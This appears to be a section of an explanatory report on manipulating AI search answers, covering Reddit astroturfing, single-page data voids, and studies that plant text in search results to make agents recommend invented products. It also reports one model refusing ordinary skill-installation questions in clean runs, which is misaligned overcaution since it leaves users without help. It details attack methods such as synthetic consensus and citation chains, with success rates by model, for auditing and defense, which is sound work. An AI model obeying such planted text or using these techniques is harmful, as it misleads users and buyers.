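The best-documented commercial case comes from r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs. It has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May 2026, its moderators announced that companies were using the community for answer engine optimization. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* publicized the case in June. The companies sold hormone replacement therapy and peptides. Peptides are a broad class of mostly injectable compounds that includes approved weight-loss drugs and substances that nobody has tested in human trials.

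One of the moderators told 404 Media that word-of-mouth marketing has always existed and is acceptable if people try a product because they like the brand (PPC Land, 2026). The moderator objected to threads that an agency had engineered from the start. In these threads, someone posts a vague question that everybody has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. The question attracts many genuine comments, and other accounts then mention a brand. The planted part is hard to see because most of the thread is real.

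The accounts are also hard to spot. TechSpot reports that many have been "warmed up" with posts on unrelated subjects, and that some belong to real people whom the companies pay or reward. The moderator said that finding them had come to depend on pattern recognition, and worried about punishing innocent members.

In the end, the moderators restricted the subject instead of trying to catch every account. They stopped accepting separate posts about peptides and hormone therapy and moved the discussion to weekly threads. This probably makes the material less useful to a manipulator, because a weekly thread's general title is less likely to match a specific question. But a member with an honest question about an approved treatment can't start a thread about it, and older threads remain available to AI tools.

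The moderators know their community well, so their account deserves some weight. But they could see only the posts, not the contracts behind them, and neither TechSpot nor PPC Land gives an example of an AI answer that the peptide posts changed. The companies' aim is therefore an inference, as it is with Pravda, but a more plausible one because PPC Land quotes a firm that openly advertises automated blog and Reddit posts for both SEO and AEO.

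A moderator later sent 404 Media a thread that seemed staged. The poster, apparently an ordinary user, asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After a series of comments, the poster edited the original post to add a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator believed that the app's creators had written the post and used bots to add comments in a planned sequence. The moderator eventually deleted the thread.

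This is what the moderator believes, but a real user answering other people's questions might have made the same edit. Whoever wrote the post, the case shows a weakness in engagement signals. After the edit added a link, any earlier votes and comments appeared to support the version with the link. It is also unclear whether AI was the target, since links are mainly useful for getting people to click.

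Other companies promote themselves without fake accounts. *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, by Landymore, reports a method that Harpreet Chatha, who runs an SEO consultancy, described to the BBC. A shoe company can publish a list of the year's best waterproof shoes on its own website, ranking its own brand first and other brands second to sixth. Chatha said that Google and ChatGPT are then likely to cite the page. He also showed that Google's AI results for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey came directly from press releases on paid distribution services.

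These lists may matter because AI tools use so many pages like them. The marketing firm Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for recommendations and found that it relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time, according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. The researcher classed about a third of these as low-authority sites. The figures don't show how many of the lists ranked their own publisher first, and a blog can contain honest advice.

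The BBC's own demonstration needed only one page. In 2026 its reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking tech journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that he put himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a sentence saying it was not satire, which seemed to work.

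Germain had found a data void, since nobody else had ranked journalists by hot-dog eating and almost nobody searched for it. The experiment shows that one page can supply the whole answer when it has no competition, but not that it could displace good sources on a subject such as mortgages. Many commercial questions fall in between, because a narrow enough question ("best hair transplant clinics in Turkey") may have few independent answers.

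When Gizmodo checked later, Google's AI Overview said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT called the claim misinformation when pressed. By then, news coverage of the hoax had supplied information where little had existed. Coverage of the glue-on-pizza mistake had the opposite effect, giving AI Overviews new pages to draw on for the same error. Google told the BBC that its AI Overviews are "99% spam-free", BGR reports. Even if that is accurate, a spammer needs to influence only the answers to the few questions that matter to its business, and an average over all searches reveals little about those.

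### Telling the practices apart

| | Link spam | Propaganda aimed at AI | Commercial manipulation of AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Sales, through visits from search engines | Political influence | Sales, through recommendations |
| Intended reader | The search engine's ranking system | Web crawlers and AI models, perhaps also people | AI tools, and often people reading the same thread |
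| Volume | Large, because each worthless page adds little | Very large, up to thousands of articles a day | Small, sometimes a single page or comment |
| What is forged | Other sites' approval, in the form of links | Agreement between outlets that look independent | A customer's experience or a reviewer's independence |
| Success | The target page ranks higher | Models repeat the claim or treat it as open to dispute | The answer recommends the product |

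The goal of a campaign often distinguishes commercial spam from propaganda better than volume, the most visible difference, because a company can publish hundreds of automated blog posts and a propagandist can plant a single false story. Among the 34 responses with Pravda links in Alyukov and colleagues' study, four used the links to support the false claim, but about ten others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Such an answer still helps a propagandist because it treats a falsehood as a matter of debate, whereas a shoe company gains little if a chatbot reports that opinions on its shoes conflict.

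An auditor should therefore measure commercial attacks and propaganda differently. For a commercial attack, the attack success rate (how often the system recommends the target) captures most of the damage. For propaganda, the auditor also has to count answers that treat a refuted claim as unsettled.

The commercial practice also differs from fake reviews, although both involve invented praise. A fake review tries to persuade a shopper, while the commercial practice tries to influence AI tools. Liao Chenxi, a marketing professor quoted in CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?*, uses "synthetic content" to mean text that companies write so that AI tools will connect a question with their product. In one of her examples, a company posts a question on a forum and answers it from another account.

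Liao and two colleagues built a mathematical model of a market in which a company's product is either good or bad, an AI tool suggests products, and shoppers check them elsewhere before buying. In this model, synthetic content can help shoppers discover good but little-known products, but it harms them when the worst products are very bad. The result depends on shoppers checking. Someone who buys an untested peptide because a chatbot recommended it may have no reliable way to check, and the worst products in that market can cause injury.

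### Search optimization under another name

Some people in the search industry see nothing new in this manipulation. John Mueller of Google warned in August 2025 that the harder someone pushes new acronyms such as GEO and AEO, the more likely they are to be spamming and scamming. The history of link farms and parasite SEO largely supports him. AI search tools also depend on search engines, so whatever gets a page into the search results helps it reach the model. In May 2026 Google extended its existing spam policy to its AI answers, treating the new practice as a form of the old one.

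But the same trick can have a different effect in an AI answer. In a classic search, a spammer who reaches third place gets one of ten links, which the user may ignore, and the user sees the site's name before reading its claims. An AI tool can repeat the page's claims in its own answer, with the source behind a small link. Germain cited a study in which people were 58% less likely to click a link when an AI Overview appeared above it, so fewer of them will notice that the shoe company wrote the list of best shoes.

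The spammer may also not need a high search ranking. A model that reads dozens of pages can pick up a sentence from any of them, although it uses the top ones most. A good Google ranking also doesn't predict whether ChatGPT will read a page, since ChatGPT's search mostly returns different pages from Google's.

Lily Ray, an SEO specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, told the BBC that AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits the hot dog case. Google has had more than two decades to learn about link farms, whereas chatbots only recently began repeating claims from a single page as fact.

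The techniques are mostly old, but they reach people in a new way. Experience with search spam is therefore useful to a buyer of an AI system, but a search engine's spam filter isn't enough. Germain's page was false, but it had none of the purchased links, fake accounts or copied text that such filters traditionally look for.

### Where the practices overlap

Propagandists and mattress companies can buy phone verification codes, aged accounts and votes from the same sellers. A suspicious account is therefore weak evidence of its user's motive, and it could promote a supplement one week and a political claim the next.

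The Pravda network also uses old-fashioned link spam. Riddle Russia reports that the network's sites are heavily optimized for search engines, and that Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign disinformation, documented that links to them were systematically inserted into Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, about 79% of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. Some may come from editors who thought the sites were news. A model that relies on Wikipedia's sources may therefore draw on Pravda sites, and a defender who protects user-generated content from advertisers also blocks one route for propaganda.

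Paid press releases are another shared channel. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, runs websites that carry both Chinese state media and advertisers' announcements. DFRLab found that the state media articles barely reached Common Crawl, because the pages load their text with a script that the archive's crawler doesn't run. The press releases didn't have this problem. Llama could complete the phone numbers and web addresses in some of them, and it reproduced a Chinese state broadcaster's release about an Iraq War documentary almost word for word. The Turkish hair clinics used the same kind of channel to reach Google's AI results.

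### The traces a campaign leaves

Automated propaganda is fairly easy to recognize, because its sites share templates, text and publishing times. Viginum even traced Pravda to a named company, an IT firm in Russian-occupied Crimea. A commercial campaign on a forum leaves much fainter traces. Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, drew up a list before looking for astroturfing (faked grassroots support) in communities about knives. Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, based the list on what sellers of Reddit comments advertise:

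- A few accounts write an outsized share of a brand's mentions in threads where people ask what to buy.
- Those accounts name the same brand nearly every time they name one.
- They have few comments, low scores and no standing in the community.
- They are young, or their histories are hidden or wiped.
- They post mostly in the communities where the brand wants attention.
- They link to a shop or an affiliate page, which pays a commission on sales.

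The r/biohackers cases suggest other signs of manipulation: a vague question that attracts brand mentions, comments that arrive in an order that looks planned, and a link that appears only after a thread has become popular.

Each of these traces has an innocent explanation. A devoted fan names one brand repeatedly, an employee may praise the company's knives in their free time, and a newcomer has a young account with few comments. A manipulator can also buy an aged account, which lacks several of the traces because its seller has already built up a history.

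Vijeh collected 51,129 comments from six knife communities and scored the 987 accounts that had written at least ten. Accounts scored high if they often named brands, particularly the same brand. The top 5%, or 49 accounts, wrote 11.3% of the 1,471 brand mentions in buying threads. To see what share chance would produce, Vijeh shuffled the account names among the mentions 1,000 times, so that prolific accounts still had many mentions but in random threads. This gave an expected share of 7.9%, so the top accounts wrote about 50 more mentions than expected, or roughly one each.

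For one brand the concentration was much stronger, with the top accounts writing 31% of its mentions in buying threads, compared with an expected 8%. That looks suspicious, although an analyst who checks many brands will usually find one that stands out. Vijeh then examined the full Reddit histories of the accounts, which were typically 4.5 years old and active in 66 communities. This was the same as in a comparison group, so the accounts were neither new nor devoted to knives. That fits real enthusiasts, but also the aged accounts that sellers advertise. Vijeh concludes that the data show concentration but not who paid for it.

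The timing of data collection also affects the result. Vijeh's first version contained 21,673 comments, most of them saved soon after each post appeared, and it showed no clear excess (7.6% against an expected 7.1%). The concentration appeared only after Vijeh went back and collected comments added over the following days. An auditor who takes a single early snapshot of a thread could miss most of the recommendations in it.

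If paid accounts are rare, most accounts that show even a good trace will be honest. Suppose that 80% of paid accounts and 5% of honest ones keep naming a single brand. If 1% of all accounts are paid, an account that does this has a 14% chance of being paid. If 10% are paid, the chance is 64%. The same behavior can therefore justify a ban in one community but not in another, and a moderator usually doesn't know what share of accounts are paid.

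Proof of payment usually has to come from outside the posts. The researchers who studied fake Amazon reviews got it by joining the groups where sellers recruited reviewers. A contract, a payment record or a former employee could also provide it. A platform can compare private data such as logins and devices. This may show that one person controls several accounts, but not who is paying.

### How common it is

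Nobody knows how common commercial manipulation of AI answers is. The documented cases show that it happens, and the firms that openly sell it show that there is a market, but neither is enough to estimate a rate. The cases come from places where someone happened to look, such as a community whose moderators were overwhelmed or a reporter's own website.

Platforms' removal figures don't measure how much manipulation occurs, because they count only what the platforms caught. 404 Media cited an earlier Reddit transparency report in which spam accounted for two-thirds of removals and content manipulation for 2.7%. If manipulators get better at avoiding detection, removals may fall while the problem grows. The share of AI-generated text doesn't measure it either, because honest people may use chatbots to polish their comments and paid commenters may write their own.

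A platform could get a usable estimate by investigating a random sample of product recommendations with its private account data. This would miss real people who are paid to post from their own accounts, so the estimate would be a minimum. No platform appears to have published one.

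## Testing how easily a system is misled

The owner of an AI system can measure how often manipulation attempts would succeed without knowing how common they are. Thomas Germain's hot-dog page was one attempt that succeeded, but it put a false claim on the live web, and a single page can't give a success rate. Researchers now test systems privately by changing the search results before they reach the model.

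### Intercepting the search results

A basic test has five steps:

1. The tester collects questions that users might ask, with several wordings of each, and invents a product that could answer them.
2. The system answers every question without interference. The tester saves the search results and answers as the clean run.
3. The tester places a small program between the system and its search engine. The program adds text recommending the invented product to the results before passing them on.
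4. The system answers the questions again, and the tester records exposure, citation, mention and endorsement separately.
5. The tester compares the two sets of answers.

An invented product's name should appear in a report only if it came from the planted text. Zhang and colleagues, who invented the restaurant Sol Azteca for their study, found no report that named an invented product unless the planted text had reached the agent. With a real product, the tester would have to subtract the mentions that appear in a run without the planted text.

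If the program adds text only to pages that the search returns on its own, the test also measures how often an attacker's text would reach the model. The program can instead insert a planted page into the results every time, but the test then measures only how the model responds to that page. Success rates from the two kinds of test aren't comparable, because the second kind assumes that the attacker has already got past the search engine.

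### How one page reaches many questions

Zhang and colleagues used the first method on three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and brunch in Detroit, with many wordings for each topic. They chose topics on which community advice is useful and manipulation could be profitable, so the results aren't representative of web searches in general.

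An attacker can't predict a user's wording, let alone the searches that an agent will derive from it. The attacker therefore needs a page that turns up whatever the wording. The researchers measure this with recurrence:

recurrence of a page = questions in the cluster for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions in the cluster

If an agent retrieves the same thread for 6 of 11 questions about antivirus software, the thread's recurrence is 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55. The YouTube video that OmniThink retrieved for all 11 product-comparison questions has a recurrence of 1. Recurrence measures only how often an agent retrieves a page, and an agent may retrieve a page every time without ever using it.

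STORM retrieved each of 163 pages of user-generated content for at least two questions in the same cluster. Co-STORM had 54 such pages and OmniThink had 40, and every agent had them in at least 10 of the 11 clusters. Questions about cancelling Xfinity, an internet service, produced the most recurring pages, with 48 in STORM alone. That cluster had 33 questions, which gave pages more chances to recur, but cluster size wasn't the only factor, since the 22 questions about weight-loss supplements produced at most one recurring page per agent, probably because health authorities' sites dominate those results.

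Co-STORM and STORM also had 37 of these pages in common, so a comment on one of those pages could reach both agents.

### Exposure times mention

For each agent and cluster, the researchers took the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in the clean runs and added about 13 words to its snippet. Since no report named the product without exposure, the overall result splits into two parts:

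mention rate = exposure rate × mention rate among exposed runs

For example, Co-STORM's mention rate of 30.7% for a single page is its exposure rate of 60.6% multiplied by 50.6%. The table gives the same calculation for each agent and each way of planting the text, though some results differ slightly because of rounding.

| Where the text was | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet of one page | 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7% | 76.2% × 48.6% = 37.1% | 57.4% × 37.8% = 21.7% |
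| Snippets of three pages | 66.1% × 61.9% = 40.9% | 87.5% × 52.4% = 45.8% | 78.7% × 41.7% = 32.8% |
| Snippets of any page in one community | 66.7% × 61.0% = 40.7% | 90.3% × 56.9% = 51.4% | 86.4% × 23.1% = 20.0% |
| Full text of three threads | 35.7% × 52.5% = 18.8% | 75.6% × 40.6% = 30.7% | 61.7% × 29.7% = 18.3% |

In the abstract, the researchers describe the study's best-known figure, 38 to 51%, as the share of reports that cite the planted text. Their results tables show that it is actually the mention rate among exposed runs, the middle number in the first row. Across all runs, 22 to 37% of reports named the product.

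An owner can see what to fix by measuring separately how often the search returns planted text and how often the model then mentions it. Suppose one system's search returns the text in 20% of runs and its model mentions it in 90% of those, while another system's figures are 90% and 20%. Both systems mention the text in 18% of runs, but the main weakness is the model in the first system and the search in the second.

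Planting text on more pages mostly helped by raising exposure. With OmniThink, however, planting it throughout a community raised exposure to 86.4%, but the mention rate fell slightly below the single-page result. OmniThink keeps only the three passages that best match each section of its report, and the planted sentence often wasn't in them.

For the last row, the researchers fetched complete Reddit threads from an archive and added about 130 words at the end of each. The planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The researchers compare this with the single-page test and conclude that full threads dilute the attack without stopping it. The other test that used three pages is a fairer comparison. The mention rate among exposed runs was 9 to 12 points lower with full threads than in that test for every agent. That comparison is still imperfect, because the text planted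 in full threads was ten times as long. It was also placed at the end of the thread, which is the worst position for an attacker.

Some topics were much easier targets than others. Agents mentioned an invented roadside assistance company in 45 to 100% of exposed runs, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30%. The researchers suggest that an unknown towing company fits naturally among alternatives to a big motoring club, whereas an unknown coin looks suspicious. These percentages are rough because each cluster had only 11 to 33 questions.

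After moderators reported manipulation in supplement communities, the researchers ran another test with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and experimental compounds. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. It reached Co-STORM, the only agent in this test, for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports named the compound (46.5% of the exposed runs and 10% of all runs). The researchers counted any report that contained the name as a recommendation. In their published example, the only mention of the compound is that some users had switched to it.

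In the main test, the questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements had almost no exposure. The difference may come from the wording. Asking for the "best supplements for weight loss" leads to health sites, while asking whether others have tried a particular compound is more likely to lead to a forum. A tester who writes only general questions like the first could therefore miss much of the risk.

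### Why the commercial tools were only partly tested

Zhang and colleagues also asked OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the 176 questions. Both search from their companies' own servers, where outsiders can't intercept the results. Attacking them would have required publishing false text on the live web and waiting for search engines to index it, which the researchers considered unethical.

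The researchers could not run the full interception test on Gemini's and OpenAI's tools, so they counted citations instead. Of the 5,157 citations from Gemini's tool, 623 (12.1%) were to user-generated content, including 19 to one video about cancelling Xfinity. For OpenAI's tool, the count was 3 of 748 (0.4%). This low figure does not prove that the tool is safe, because an agent can use a page without citing it. OpenAI and Google could run the full interception test themselves, and a large customer could ask for the results.

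### Thirteen models and the same planted pages

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method. Its test framework, SearchGEO, answers an agent's searches from saved Google results, with planted pages replacing the first result or the first three out of ten. The agent's first search always returns planted pages, while later searches on other matters go to the live web and return none.

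The 44 questions cover health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question once without planted text and six times with it, for a total of 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacked. The researchers describe five kinds of attack and tested the first in two versions.

| Attack | What the agent receives | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
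| Hidden text, as an instruction | A page with a command that human visitors can't see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text, as evidence | A page with a false research finding that human visitors can't see | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A snippet that promotes the product, attached to a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority | One page that appears to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
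| Synthetic consensus | Three different kinds of source that agree without citing each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An apparent authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden commands hardly ever worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, false findings hidden in the same places were much more effective. The researchers conclude that models have learned to refuse suspicious instructions but not to doubt suspicious evidence.

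The attack success rate over all six conditions was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0%) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.8%), and highest for Gemini 3 Flash (31.4%). The other two Gemini models had rates of 21.2% and 25.8%, and the remaining eight models had rates between 6.4% and 20.1%. No model recommended an invented product in the clean runs, according to the judge's results after the researchers corrected one error.

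These overall rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Half of the conditions almost never succeed, which pulls the average down. With only forged authority, synthetic consensus and citation chains included, the average for all models rises from 13.4% to 25.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rises from 31.4% to 55.3%. A buyer comparing two products needs to know which attacks each score includes.

A score of 0% also doesn't mean the true rate is zero. By a common rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 1.1% for 264 trials. The limit is higher here because the trials reuse the same 44 questions and so aren't independent.

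Models also resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other sources. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches per case, and the researchers infer that it relied mostly on what it already knew. Knowledge from training is a good defense for questions about password managers, a field with many established names, but it helps less when the subject is new.

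### Choosing a skill to install

Chen and colleagues then asked about a newer subject, skills for the agent OpenClaw. An endorsement is more dangerous here because the answer can include a command that installs the skill. They tested ten high-stakes tasks, each with and without three planted sources that recommended an invented skill.

GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer to all ten questions in the clean runs. With the planted sources, it recommended the invented skill and gave the exact installation command all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the skill, but it didn't give a useful answer in any clean run. In eight of those ten runs, it rejected OpenClaw or the idea of installing a skill for it.

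The researchers repeated the attack with six tasks on each of three skill platforms. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill in 17 of the 18 cases, the larger GPT-5.5 in 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

GPT-5.4-mini went from near-perfect resistance to almost none. The most likely explanation is that it had no established skills to choose instead, and the search results offered little honest evidence against the invented skills. The test doesn't confirm this, because the researchers didn't vary the amount of honest evidence separately, and ten tasks is a small sample.

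Claude's result shows why a test needs questions with a good answer as well as attacks, since a system that rejects everything would have an attack success rate of 0%. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the agent only had to read information, such as flight prices, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave a useful answer in only one.

### Failed attacks that still change the answer

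An answer can move toward the attacker's claims without recommending the product. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had a judge model score each answer from 0 (matches a checked reference answer) to 1 (states the attacker's claims as fact). They call an answer a silent shift when it doesn't endorse the product but scores at least 0.3 higher than the same model's clean answer.

Across all models, 183 of 2,973 failed attacks (6.2%) produced a silent shift. The share was 15.0% for citation chains. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight silent shifts in 264 cases.

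Some of these silent shifts are probably noise, because both the answer and the judge's score can vary between runs. Hidden instructions almost never succeeded and on average moved answers slightly away from the attacker's claim, yet 2.5% of their failures counted as silent shifts. If that is roughly the noise level, citation chains caused real shifts in about 12% of their failures. Running the clean test twice and comparing the answers would measure the noise directly.

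The judge is another source of error. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers, wrote the planted pages and was one of the 13 models under test. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's own answers, and the two judges agreed every time. But only two attacks on GPT-5.4-mini had succeeded in the main test, so the sample can't have contained many difficult cases. A better check would be for people to read a random sample of answers from the models that the attacks affected most.

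A system shouldn't grade its own answers. After successful attacks on technology questions, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, while the outside judge rated the same answers at 0.30.

For their main measure, Zhang and colleagues searched each report for the invented name instead of using judges. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it also counts reports that warn readers against the product. A tester can search for the name first, then have a person or a model read only the reports that contain it.

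### Does repeating a claim work?

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to test how the number of planted sources affects the success rate. With synthetic consensus, the rate rose from 39% for one source to 55% for two and 77% for three. Showing the same forged institutional page two or three times made almost no difference.

This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that all 13 models they tested switched to the less trusted answer when the table containing it appeared twice, even if both copies had the same username. However, the studies used different models and tasks.

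In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) had several models each read news reports about an invented person and judge whether a claim was true. The table shows how often three of the models accepted 80 false claims.

| Reports of the false claim | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
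| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |

Identical copies from three outlets strongly affected the small models Llama 3.2 and phi4. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the copies produced a rise from 64 to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but three different wordings worked every time. These findings fit both earlier results, since Schuster and colleagues tested mostly small, older models and Chen and colleagues tested a newer Gemini.

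How easily a model is misled also depends on the task. In the earlier experiment, Llama 3.2 3B followed a repeated table from a single user, but here it never followed three copies from a single outlet. Schuster and colleagues made their models choose between two contradictory answers without reasoning first, so any small advantage could decide the outcome. An agent that searches freely can recommend something else, keep searching or leave the claim out.

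It is less clear what makes additional sources effective. In SearchGEO, a second source adds a new publisher, page type and wording all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to respond mainly to the wording. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) also suggests that publishers' names alone add little. In its test, a small model, Qwen3-4B, read three reports that all depended on one unsupported claim. The model wrongly treated the claim as verified in 75.0% of cases when one publisher had issued all three reports and in 78.3% when several publishers had. The difference is too small to be reliable, but the 75% starting rate left little room for an increase.

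An auditor can test any system under the four conditions in the table. A system that ignores identical copies of a false claim may still be misled by reworded copies, which a language model can produce for a fraction of a cent each.

The rise from 39% to 77% was measured on one model with 44 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Moving the three planted sources to the middle or bottom of the list gave 64% and 77% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. The increase with more sources is too large to dismiss as chance.

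### When the attacker is already on the list

The highest success rates come from tests that leave out the search engine. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, gave four models lists of ten Amazon products and added text to the last one. In the most effective versions of their method, CORE, a language model drafts a comparison or a customer review and revises it according to how the target model ranks the products. With the best type of text, the last product came first in 80.3% of trials, up from 0% without it. For home and kitchen products, CORE also did better than four earlier ranking attacks.

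The test was easier than what an attacker usually faces, because the product was already among the ten candidates and the attacker could try text on the same model repeatedly. The four models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 4, are also old. Raising a product's rank doesn't necessarily make the answer worse, because the products were real and the tenth result on Amazon may be a good one.

Many academic tests also assume that the altered text is already among the retrieved results. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five studies of GEO in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* and found that all five made this assumption. Only one tested live products, using pages on the researchers' own website. Companies that sell GEO can't assume their text will be retrieved, so they track live answers over weeks and adjust it.

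Success rates that assume a planted page reaches the system are therefore upper limits for an attacker who still has to get it there. If planted pages reached Gemini 3 Flash for 20% of relevant questions, its 31.4% success rate would fall to about 6%. Zhang and colleagues measure exposure, but they assume that the comment stays online and that the search engine picks it up. If moderators removed half of the planted comments before the search engine picked them up, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 15%.

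*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Like the hot dog case, this shows that someone can place false content online and have chatbots repeat it, but not how often this works.

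### Newer models need new tests

The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0%) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.8%) may not hold for later models. Bi and colleagues tested ten models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 120 shopping questions. The agents searched a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which the researchers had added 770 pages promoting invented brands. In the simplest version, these pages only made a claim promoting the brand. The second version put the claim in a buying guide, ranking or review, and the third presented it with ratings, certificates and reports.

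In runs where it saw an invented brand, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the brand 29.7% of the time with the simplest pages, 38.6% with the guides and 51.6% with the apparent evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 33.3%, 47.6% and 46.8%. With the apparent evidence, rates across the ten models ranged from 31.7% to 69.4%.

This doesn't prove that the newer models are worse, because the questions, planted pages and search tools all differed from SearchGEO's. The only model in both studies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a rate of 20.1% in SearchGEO and 35.9 to 43.8% here, so the choice of test alone can change a score a great deal. A good score in one test is therefore weak evidence about other models or even other kinds of question.

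The agents rarely checked what they read. With ordinary instructions, they searched for the invented brand and then read something new from an honest source in about 2% of the exposed runs. Still, the two models tested both ways recommended invented brands less often when they could search and open pages themselves than when they received one fixed set of pages. Tests should therefore use the complete agent, since a model reading saved pages may behave differently.

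An upgrade can also introduce new failures even when fewer attacks succeed overall. In Chen and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded in 83 of 264 cases on Gemini 3 Flash and in 68 on the later Gemini 3.5 Flash. But 19 of those 68 attacks had not succeeded on the older model, so an owner who retested only the attacks that had succeeded before would have missed them.

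## Defenses inside the AI system

A builder can try to lower the exposure rate or the mention rate among exposed runs. Blocking or down-weighting a source lowers exposure. Instructing the model, training it or reorganizing its evidence makes it less likely to repeat the planted text it reads. Each defense has a drawback, and researchers have tested most of them on only a few models.

### Dropping user-generated content

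Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from using eight entire sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions with and without the block. The block kept text planted on those sites from reaching the agent. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average number of citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9.

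Without user-generated content (UGC), the reports were almost as good by the researchers' measures. A small language model graded them from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A score for how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that dropping UGC degrades the reports. The researchers argue that the grade mostly reflects the writing ability of the model that produced the reports, and that neither measure captures the value of first-hand experience.

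They may be right, since a report on brunch in Detroit that draws only on restaurants' own websites could be fluent but useless. This is an argument rather than a finding, but a builder could test it by asking people who know the subject to compare the two versions without knowing which is which.

The loss from blocking UGC probably depends on the question. Agents retrieved few recurring UGC pages about weight-loss supplements, so a block would remove little there. For restaurants, it would remove the opinions of regular customers. A block also wouldn't exclude small forums missing from the list, hacked pages, or a shoe company's own ranking of the best shoes.

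### Why detectors missed the planted text

A builder could instead keep UGC and screen it. Some earlier attacks used strings of words that a computer had optimized to fool a retrieval system. These strings often read like gibberish, so a filter can catch them by their perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly.

Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors of this kind on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 ordinary snippets of similar length. The best detector would correctly tell a planted snippet from an ordinary one in 67.5% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The planted snippets were less surprising than the ordinary ones, presumably because a language model had written the additions and people write less predictably. A filter that removed surprising text would therefore have discarded honest comments first. Removing the least surprising text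 instead wouldn't help much, because the two groups overlap so heavily that the filter would discard many well-written honest comments.

Checking the finished report didn't work either, because adding one restaurant hardly changes a report of about 500 words. The researchers compared each successfully attacked report with the clean report for the same question. Average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 between clean reports for different questions on the same topic.

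That baseline is too easy to beat, because two answers to the same question should resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. Two clean runs of the same question would be a fairer comparison, but in practice an owner has no clean report to compare with. It might work better to check which recommendations disappear when the agent rewrites its answer without a particular source. The agent would have to do this for each source, and the researchers didn't test it.

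A language model could also screen the snippets. Screening only UGC would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls the agents make, and screening every page would add 33 to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but didn't measure how many planted snippets the screening would catch. Like a moderator, the model would have trouble telling a planted recommendation from an honest one. A small classifier trained for the job would need less computation per snippet, but training it would require labeled examples of planted and honest comments, and the researchers say no such dataset exists.

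### Down-weighting a site

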